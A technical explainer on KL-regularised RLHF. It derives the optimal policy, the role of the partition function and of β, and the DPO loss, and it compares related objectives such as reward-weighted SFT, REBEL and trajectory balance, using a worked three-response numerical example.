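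The optimal policy and the reference therefore determine the differences between rewards, but not their absolute level. In the example, the log-ratios of C and A differ by 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, which is also the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies Z by e¹⁰ and raises β log Z by 10, but π* stays the same because the extra factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that π* is also unchanged by adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on reward differences, so with either the rewards or the log-ratios it predicts that people prefer C to A 88% of the time.

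### Smaller and larger β

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

| β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average reward | KL from the reference | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
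| 5 | 42.9% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 16.3% | 80.1% | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.84 |

As β grows, π* approaches the reference policy and β log Z approaches the reference policy's average reward, 0.7. As β shrinks toward zero, π* concentrates on C and β log Z approaches the highest reward, 2. So β log Z is a soft maximum that lies between the average reward and the highest reward.

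The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward model. Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their summarisation runs. At that value, if the reward model overrates a response by one unit, the optimal policy inflates its probability relative to other responses by a factor of about 485 million.

When several responses tie for the highest reward, a small β doesn't favour any one of them. Dymetman studies this case with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, the KL divergence of this limit from the reference is −log 0.1, or about 2.3 nats.

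The effect of a given β depends on the reference policy, which makes the value of β hard to interpret. A policy that is right 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if the reference is right half the time. Using 0.23 with the second reference would produce a policy that is right 99% of the time. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate and computing β from it, which requires an estimate of the reference policy's success rate.

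### The objective as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and divides by a constant so that the results add up to one. The formula for π* has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior.

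Their derivation sets β to 1 and introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is optimal, which is "yes" with probability exp(r). A probability can't exceed one, so rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example meets this condition without changing π*. The three responses are then optimal with probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and a response sampled from the reference policy is optimal with probability 0.378. By Bayes' rule, given that a response is optimal, it is A, B or C with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the same as under π*.

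The KL-regularised objective is a lower bound on log 0.378, which is −0.973. With the shifted rewards, the bound is −1.3 for the reference policy and reaches −0.973 at π*. Adjusting a model's parameters to raise such a bound is called variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complex to compute. PPO-based RLHF can be read as an instance of variational inference.

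The evidence here comes from a score, and exp(r/β) isn't the probability of any observed data, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls it a pseudo-likelihood. The value of β determines how much weight this evidence gets. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which has the same effect as updating on the same evidence twice. In the example, a first round of training with β = 1 gives 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9%. If that policy becomes the reference for a second round, the optimum is 3.7%, 16.3% and 80.1%, the same as for a single round with β = 0.5. Updating the reference between rounds therefore weakens the penalty even though β stays the same.

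The Bayesian reading gives a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on flaws in the reward model. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, although a language model that always gives the same answer is undesirable. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps some of the reference policy's variety.

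It also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Training can fail because π* itself is bad, for example when the reward model has errors and β is low, or because the trained policy is far from π*. The target can also be approximated without reinforcement learning. In the example, one could draw many responses from the reference policy, weight them by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this to agents whose underlying language model can't be retrained. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel and, at certain steps, drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, using a small trained model to predict future reward. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this beat prompting alone, and with enough attempts it also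 beat training with GRPO. The method only approximates sampling from π*, because the small model predicts ordinary future reward instead of the exponential average the theory requires.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without the KL penalty makes text degenerate, while methods that minimise other divergences from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution. This conclusion fits the experiments with learned rewards better than those with checked answers. Shah and colleagues got their best results on a code-reasoning task with no KL penalty, and without the penalty the objective has no target distribution of this kind.

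### What the formula leaves open about training

The formula gives the optimal policy, but a training algorithm may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in a test that used a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, as in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at fairly low divergences. At higher ones, the continuations with the most weight are so rare in the reference model's output that estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples.

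Training can fail to reach π* even without sampling noise. Dymetman trained a toy model on all 27 sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, with a reward for sequences whose first and last tokens match. The model could represent π* exactly, and the program computed exact gradients without sampling. With a small β, the policy still collapsed towards very few sequences when training started from the reference policy. The early gradient towards rewarded sequences was so steep that the policy became concentrated before it could get near π*. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

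Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers limited guidance on choosing settings and doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. Bai and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022.

The objective can never exceed β log Z, so dividing a policy's average KL-adjusted reward by β gives a lower bound on log Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) combines lower bounds with upper bounds, and the gap between them limits how far a method's samples can be from the target distribution. Without an upper bound, a rising average KL-adjusted reward shows that the policy is getting closer to π* but not how far away it still is.

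### The partition function as a baseline

Rafailov and colleagues use β log Z to explain why policy-gradient training can be unstable. They write the aim of training as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which is the same as maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is the KL-adjusted reward minus β log Z(x). The subtracted term is a baseline, so leaving it out doesn't change the best policy but can make the gradient estimates much noisier.

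In the three-response example, suppose the policy has already reached π*. With the baseline, every response has a weight of 1.027 − 1.027 = 0, so no sample changes the policy. Without it, REINFORCE raises the log-probability of whichever response it samples, with a weight of 1.027. These updates cancel on average, but each one moves the policy away from the optimum. If the reward model's arbitrary zero point were 10 units lower, so that the rewards were 10, 11 and 12, the updates would be more than ten times as large.

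Away from the optimum, the policy's own average reward is a better baseline than β log Z. At the start of training, the average squared weight is 1.10 without a baseline, 0.72 with β log Z, and 0.61 with the policy's average reward, which is 0.7. PPO's value network is trained to estimate this average. By the formula for J(π), a policy's average KL-adjusted reward is β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), so the two baselines converge as the policy approaches π*.

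Rafailov and colleagues call β log Z the soft value function of the reference policy and discuss two substitutes for it. The first is a learned value function, which can be hard to train. The second is to normalise rewards using a human-written response, which they describe as essentially a one-sample estimate of β log Z. Such an estimate is just the sample's reward. In the example, a single draw from the reference policy would give 0, 1 or 2, averaging 0.7 over many draws, whereas β log Z is 1.027. Ziegler and colleagues instead shift all rewards so that the reference model's average is zero. This removes a large common offset but doesn't correct for differences in Z(x) between prompts.

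The argument shows why a baseline matters, but not that PPO is unstable with one. There is evidence from a related method that a good baseline helps in practice. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues trained models to match target distributions by minimising the forward KL divergence. This method weights each sample by a ratio whose average is exactly Z, whatever the current policy, so Z is a natural baseline. Subtracting it helped the models better meet constraints on topic, sentiment and gender balance, and made training more stable with small batches.

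A poor estimate of β log Z does more harm when it is part of the training target, as in methods that sample from the current policy, treat it as the reference for the next update, and fit each log-ratio to (r − β log Z)/β. Estimating Z from a few samples is unreliable when β is small. In the example with β = 0.1, C accounts for almost all of Z, but four samples from the reference will not include C 41% of the time. The estimate of β log Z is then at most 1, while the true value is 1.84.

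The training method for the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models replaces β log Z with the average reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that this is accurate only when β is large. With β = 1 in the example, the target log-ratios become −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, which would require probabilities of 25%, 40% and 73%. These add up to more than one, so no policy can match all three targets. Xu, Lu and colleagues prove that the best-fitting policy is the exact optimum of a different objective, which adds a second penalty on large changes in probability. This penalty makes the updates more cautious, especially when the average reward is low. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the method was more stable than GRPO and performed better, so the inaccurate approximation was useful even though the method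 no longer aims for π*.

DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt. β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

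## Deriving DPO from the optimal policy

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a preference from the difference between two rewards. With each reward written in terms of the optimal policy, that difference is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [ β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) + β log Z(x) ]

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with each sign and cancels:

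P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B. They differ by 1, as do the rewards of 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer C to B is 73% whether it is calculated from the log-ratios or the rewards. The log-ratio calculation doesn't require Z, which cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. If people compared answers to two different prompts, the two partition functions would differ and would not cancel.

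Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and choose its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

loss(π) = − average over pairs of log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the separate network's score replaced by the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The policy π is already optimal for this reward, so fitting the reward to the preference labels also trains the policy, and no reinforcement learning stage is needed.

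Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, while the policy in training gives them −40 and −44. The log-ratios are 2 and −4, a gap of 6 nats. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.6 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, so the predicted probability of the observed label is 65% and the loss is 0.44.

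Z(x) also cancels for rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which people pick the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Z(x) cancels at each step because every response in the list shares the same prompt. In the example, the model gives the ranking C, B, A a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or 49%.

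### A likelihood for labels, not for text

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of a response's text, whereas DPO maximises the likelihood of the preference labels. In DPO, the prompt and both responses are inputs, and the model predicts only which response the labeller chose. The probability that the model writes a response can differ from the probability that people prefer it. In the example, the optimal policy writes C 52.9% of the time, but people rank C first with probability 66.5%.

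The DPO loss does not reward a high absolute probability for the chosen response. If the policy in the earlier calculation gave the two responses log-probabilities of −50 and −54 instead of −40 and −44, the gap would still be 6 nats and the loss would still be 0.44. The chosen response would be about 22,000 times less likely than before, and about 3,000 times less likely than under the reference policy.

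The three-response example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose labellers compare only B and C, and 73% of the labels favour C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Implicit reward of C minus B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0.69 |
| π* | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Mostly A | 90% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Never A | 0% | 35.6% | 64.4% | 1 | 0.58 |

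The last three policies all reach the lowest possible loss, but one of them produces the preferred response C less than a third as often as the reference does. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. In practice, the probability of chosen responses often falls during training, which is called likelihood displacement.

More comparisons remove the ambiguity. If labellers also compare A and B, and 73% prefer B, the best policy must make B 1.63 times as likely as A and C 1.81 times as likely as B. Since the three probabilities add up to one, only π* satisfies both conditions. The policy's normalisation replaces the partition function, but only when comparisons connect all the responses. For a real prompt, labellers compare only a handful of an enormous number of possible responses.

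The derivation also assumes that the reference policy is a sensible starting point for the responses in the data. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, and people then label them. Practitioners usually prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. If the supervised model behind the dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model by maximising the likelihood of the chosen responses. They did this for their dialogue experiments, where the responses came from a large model they could not identify.

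### The gradient

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and here u is the lead of the chosen response in implicit reward. The reference policy is frozen, so only the log-probabilities under π contribute to the gradient:

∇loss = −β × average of σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response by an amount that depends on the weight σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ). This weight equals the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite label, so it is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. The appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two rewards in this weight, but the main text has them in the correct order.

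| Lead of the chosen response | Log-ratio gap, β = 0.1 | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Weight | Weight × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 10 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 30 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 5, the pair's weight falls to about 1/75 of its initial value. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or has barely separated.

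When people disagree, the weights also determine where training settles. In the example, 73% of labels favour C over B. At a lead of 1, each of those labels has a weight of 0.27, and each of the 27% that favour B has a weight of 0.73. The total push in each direction is 0.73 × 0.27, so the updates cancel and the lead stays at 1.

All tokens in a response share one weight, since DPO has no value network to divide the credit between them. But if both responses open with the same words, the log-probability of that opening appears in both terms and cancels, so the gradient comes only from the first differing token onward.

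If the weight were constant, training would maximise log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which has no maximum because the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind, called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a coefficient of at most 1 on the lowering term. When they asked the trained model to summarise Reddit posts, it repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. This supports using the weight, but the paper shows only two of these outputs and doesn't report whether a lower learning rate or a shorter run would have prevented the failure.

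### Which rewards a policy can represent

Rafailov and colleagues show that replacing a free-standing reward with β times a log-ratio loses no generality, as long as the policy can be any distribution. This holds even though the log-ratio must correspond to a policy whose probabilities add up to one, while a reward model can output any numbers.

Rafailov et al. (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Such a difference affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so it is enough to learn any reward function equivalent to the true one.

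Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every class contains a reward function of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class produces such a function. The new reward is in the same class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt, and the formula for the optimal policy under r shows that the new reward equals β times that policy's log-ratio.

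There is also only one such function in each class. If two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp( f(x)/β ) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so exp( f(x)/β ) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero.

In the example with β = 1, the class that contains the rewards 0, 1 and 2 has the implicit rewards −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. With β = 0.5, they are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. The differences between the rewards stay the same, but all three shift by the same amount so that the partition function equals 1 for each β. DPO therefore fixes the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley–Terry model in the one way that gives the optimal policy without further calculation.

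The theorem applies to distributions in general, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, 2025) show that, with unlimited labels, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the network can represent the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO gives the same policy as the KL-regularised objective. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the labellers compared.

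### What β does without a sampled penalty

In PPO-based RLHF, β multiplies a penalty that the program computes for every response it samples. DPO samples no responses and its loss has no penalty term. Instead, β converts the strength of a preference into a change in the policy. If a fraction p of labellers prefer y_w, the loss for that pair is lowest when the log-ratio gap is

log( p / (1 − p) ) / β

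For a 73% preference the numerator is 1. Rafailov and colleagues use a default β of 0.1, which gives a gap of 10 nats and multiplies the reference policy's odds between the responses by about 22,000. For summarisation they use 0.5, which gives a gap of 2 nats and multiplies the odds by 7.4. For a reward difference of 1, the KL-regularised optimum changes the odds by the same factors, so at the minimum of the loss β has the same effect as a KL coefficient.

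Practitioners usually read it this way. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets it move away. He adds that the dataset and β together fix DPO's final KL divergence in advance, whereas online reinforcement learning penalises each new sample and can adjust the penalty during training.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, argues that β combines several quantities. Suppose annotators' judgements have a noise scale s, so that they prefer one response to another with probability σ(reward difference / s). Let λ be the KL coefficient. At the optimum, the reward difference is λ times the log-ratio gap, so the observed label has probability σ((λ/s) × gap). DPO's β is therefore λ/s.

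Preference labels reveal only the ratio of the KL coefficient to the noise scale s. A coefficient of 0.1 with s = 1 gives the same loss as a coefficient of 0.2 with s = 2. The usual convention sets s to 1, which measures rewards in units of annotator noise and makes β equal to the KL coefficient. Two-stage RLHF has the same ambiguity, because a reward model fitted with s = 1 absorbs the noise into the scale of its scores.

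β also affects the speed of training. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap is −β σ(−β × gap), which is −β/2 at the start. Lowering β therefore has two opposing effects: the gap at the minimum gets larger, but each step towards it gets smaller.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, with plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. The final KL divergence from the reference was highest at an intermediate β, with 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest values of β the policy hardly moved, although the usual reading predicts that it would move furthest there.

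A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when the derivative falls below some tolerance τ. If β is less than 2τ, the derivative is already too small at the start, and the policy does not move. For larger β, training stops when the gap reaches log( β/τ − 1 ) / β, which peaks when β is about 4.6τ. In Kruzhilov's runs, τ was about 0.0006, so the policy does not move when β is below 0.0012 and moves furthest when β is about 0.0028.

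These values are far below the usual range, and most practitioners use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation is nearly complete for values of β between 0.01 and 0.2. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that the constant Adam uses to prevent division by zero dominates. In AdamW runs with a β of one millionth or less, the policy stayed close to the reference, while a run with β = 0.001 learned normally. The usual reading is therefore a reasonable guide for ordinary DPO training, but with plain gradient descent the learning rate has to change along with β.

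Comparing DPO losses is an unreliable way to choose β, because the loss depends on β and the gap only through their product. A gap of 100 nats with β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 50 nats with β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained two models on the UltraFeedback dataset with these values of β, halving the learning rate for β = 0.02. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

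Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged but gives every run the same initial derivative of −1/2 with respect to the gap. As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss becomes minus half the gap, which amounts to the unweighted objective that led Rafailov and colleagues' model to generate strings of "when". In Kruzhilov's experiments, training with this limiting loss was less stable than with any positive β, yet it reached one of the two lowest validation losses on a common scale. Removing the weight therefore doesn't always ruin a model within a finite run, but it does remove what stops the gap from growing.

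### Noiseless labels

With a positive β, the gap that minimises the loss is finite only if labellers disagree. That gap is log( p / (1 − p) ) / β, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. For a unanimous pair, the loss −log σ(β × gap) keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches its lower bound of zero. The next table gives the log-ratio gap, in nats, at which a unanimous pair reaches a given loss.

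| Loss | Gap with β = 1 | Gap with β = 0.5 | Gap with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 69 |

Each tenfold reduction in loss widens the gap by another 2.3/β nats. A larger β makes the gap smaller at any given loss, but for every β the gap keeps growing as the loss falls.

This matters because most datasets contain only one label per pair. Even if 27% of people would have chosen the other response, a single label looks unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where each response appears in only one pair and the model can set its probability independently. It proves that, for any positive β, the loss approaches its minimum only as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero. The chosen responses need some positive probability,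 however small, and the rest can go to responses that never appear in the data. β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change the limit.

Language models share parameters across prompts, so they don't meet the independence condition exactly. If similar pairs have conflicting labels and the network can't fit each one separately, the disagreement keeps the gaps finite. Fisch and colleagues nevertheless consider their case close to practice, since models have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer labels. Training also ends after a limited number of steps, so the learning rate and stopping point help determine how far the policy moves.

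A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but any trained reward model gives finite scores, and developers can regularise it or stop its training early. For positive β, the KL-regularised objective is then maximised at a finite log-ratio gap, equal to the reward difference divided by β. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this limit. IPO, an alternative loss from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), addresses this by giving the gap a finite target.

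## Other direct objectives and what each keeps of the KL-regularised one

The formula for π* leads to other training objectives besides DPO. Weighted likelihood methods train the policy to imitate responses from the reference policy, weighted to resemble draws from π*. Regression methods use squared error to fit each response's log-ratio to its reward. Other, more loosely related losses use preference pairs or single labels, and some of these are not derived from the KL-regularised objective.

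### Weighted likelihood

PPO moves the policy towards π* by lowering KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. The opposite direction, the forward KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π), averages over responses from π*, and minimising it means maximising their average log-probability. Nobody can sample from π* directly, but its formula turns this average into one over the reference policy:

Σ_y π*(y|x) log π(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) log π(y|x)

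One can therefore sample responses from the reference policy, score them, and fine-tune on them as in SFT, weighting each response by exp(r/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls this reward-weighted SFT.

In the three-response example with β = 1, ten typical samples from the reference policy are five As, three Bs and two Cs. Each A has weight 1, each B 2.72 and each C 7.39, so the total weights are 5 for A, 8.2 for B and 14.8 for C. The weighted likelihood is highest when the policy's probabilities match these totals' shares of the overall weight, which are 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9%, the same as under π*.

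The usual form of the loss leaves out the factor 1/Z(x). This makes no difference if the network can represent π* for every prompt. Otherwise, prompts with high rewards dominate training. With β = 0.1, adding 1 to every reward for a prompt multiplies its weight by about 22,000, although π* stays the same. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt removes this effect, but amounts to estimating Z(x) from the samples.

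Such estimates are poor when β is small. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. This is because most of Z comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above average, which the reference policy almost never produces.

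Practitioners often use cruder weights. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward function ranks them, and training continues on the best. The chosen responses get weight 1 and the rest get 0. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, keeping all the correct answers gives the exact limit of π* as β approaches zero.

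With graded rewards, picking the best of n responses only approximates π*. Best-of-four sampling in the example gives A, B and C with probabilities of 6%, 35% and 59%. Compared with the reference policy, this multiplies the odds of B over A by 9.3 and the odds of C over B by 2.6. B's reward is one unit higher than A's, and C's is one unit higher than B's, so π* would multiply both odds by the same factor. No value of β gives the best-of-four distribution, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards and ignores the size of the differences.

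Filtering also discards any information in the incorrect solutions. On LeetCode programming problems, Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct solutions only, and its average pass rate fell from 20.9% to 18.8%. DPO, which also lowers the probability of worse solutions, raised it to 30.2%.

### Covering the target or concentrating on part of it

Both directions of the KL divergence are lowest at π*, so the choice of direction matters only when the policy can't match π*. Suppose π* assigns 49.5% probability to each of two good responses and 1% to a bad one, and the network can represent only the two policies below.

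| Policy: first good, second good, bad | Forward KL(π* ‖ π) | Reverse KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Weighted likelihood favours the even split, which covers both good responses but produces the bad one a third of the time. This tendency is called mass-covering (or mode-covering). The KL direction PPO uses favours the policy that nearly drops one of the good responses, which is called mode-seeking. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that highly expressive models may reduce this difference, since they can represent the target more closely.

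*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every response a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few responses. This guarantee is weak because the probability can be tiny. With β = 0.1 in the three-response example, π* gives A a probability of about five in a billion.

Diversity is one reason to prefer the forward KL, which puts no limit on the penalty for dropping a response. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, adds a guarantee that if the forward KL is below δ, no outcome's probability is wrong by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for the reverse KL, so it isn't a reason to prefer the forward direction.

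*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats the forward KL as ideal but intractable, and approximates it within small groups of responses from the current policy. The approximation can't restore a good response that the policy never samples.

A policy that covers the target can still lose old abilities. Lambert explains that fitting new data by forward KL can pull probability away from the model's earlier behaviour, while reverse KL can shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest unchanged. The target π* includes the reference policy as a factor, but this protects earlier behaviour only if the samples represent it.

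### Regression on the reward

At the optimum, the KL-adjusted reward of every response equals β log Z(x). Squaring the difference between the two gives a loss that is zero at π*:

loss(π) = average of [ r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

The responses can come from any source, and if that source gives every response nonzero probability, π* is the only policy with zero loss. Each response also has its own target log-ratio, which in the example with β = 1 is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. DPO fits only the differences between these log-ratios.

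The gradient shows how close this is to PPO's problem. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

2β × average of [ R(x, y) − β log Z(x) ] ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the KL-adjusted reward. If the responses come from the current policy, this is the REINFORCE update with β log Z(x) as the baseline, and any other baseline gives the same average gradient. An error in Z(x) therefore changes the average update only when the responses come from elsewhere, such as a fixed dataset or an earlier version of the policy.

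Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, remove Z(x) as DPO does, by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Their loss for a pair y and y′ is

[ β log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) − ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) ]²

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the current round of training. For C and A in the example, with β = 1, the target log-ratio gap is 2. The loss requires a reward for each response, not just a label, so it usually needs a reward model. In return, every pair has a finite target, whereas a pair with one DPO label has none. REBEL needs no value network or clipping. Gao and colleagues show that one step on the loss using Gauss–Newton, a standard approximation for least squares, gives the natural policy gradient, an older and more computationally demanding algorithm that PPO approximates.

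If REBEL fits every reward difference perfectly, the new policy is proportional to π_t exp(r/β), which is the KL-regularised optimum with π_t as the reference. The first round gives π* if training starts from π_ref. Each later round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, which weakens the penalty for moving away from π_ref unless the reward includes such a penalty.

A loss that compares pairs may lower the probability of one response even if both are better than what the model now produces. Matrenok and colleagues give this as a reason to fit each response separately, which requires a value for Z(x).

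### Ways to handle the partition function

Trajectory balance comes from GFlowNets, which are models that learn to sample objects in proportion to a given score. When that score is π_ref exp(r/β), the trajectory balance loss equals the squared regression loss divided by β². Bartoldson and colleagues estimate log Z(x) by averaging the KL-adjusted reward over a group of responses to the same prompt and dividing by β.

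The estimate can be far off early in training. In the three-response example, it averages 0.7 at the start, while log Z is 1.027. The error does no harm, because the sum of squared distances from a group's mean is a fixed multiple of the sum of squared differences between its pairs. The loss is therefore equivalent to REBEL's averaged over all pairs in the group, and Z(x) cancels. This lets Bartoldson and colleagues train on stored responses from slightly older policies while other machines generate new ones, which made training at least four times as fast.

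*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a reasoning model with the same squared loss, using the policy from the start of each round as the reference. The paper gives two estimates of β log Z(x). One is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the samples, which is accurate with enough samples. The other is the average reward.

Using the average reward leaves out the average log-ratio, which trajectory balance includes, and this makes the updates more conservative. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and β is 0.05. The exact optimal policy solves it almost every time, while the optimal policy under the loss with the average reward solves it about 90% of the time.

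The exact target is less useful when samples are scarce. Xu, Lu and colleagues found that training with the estimated partition function was highly unstable and could collapse even at much larger values of β. Their analysis suggests that each prompt needs at least on the order of 1/(success rate) samples, or about ten in this example. The average reward is easier to estimate.

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. They replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so

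Z = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

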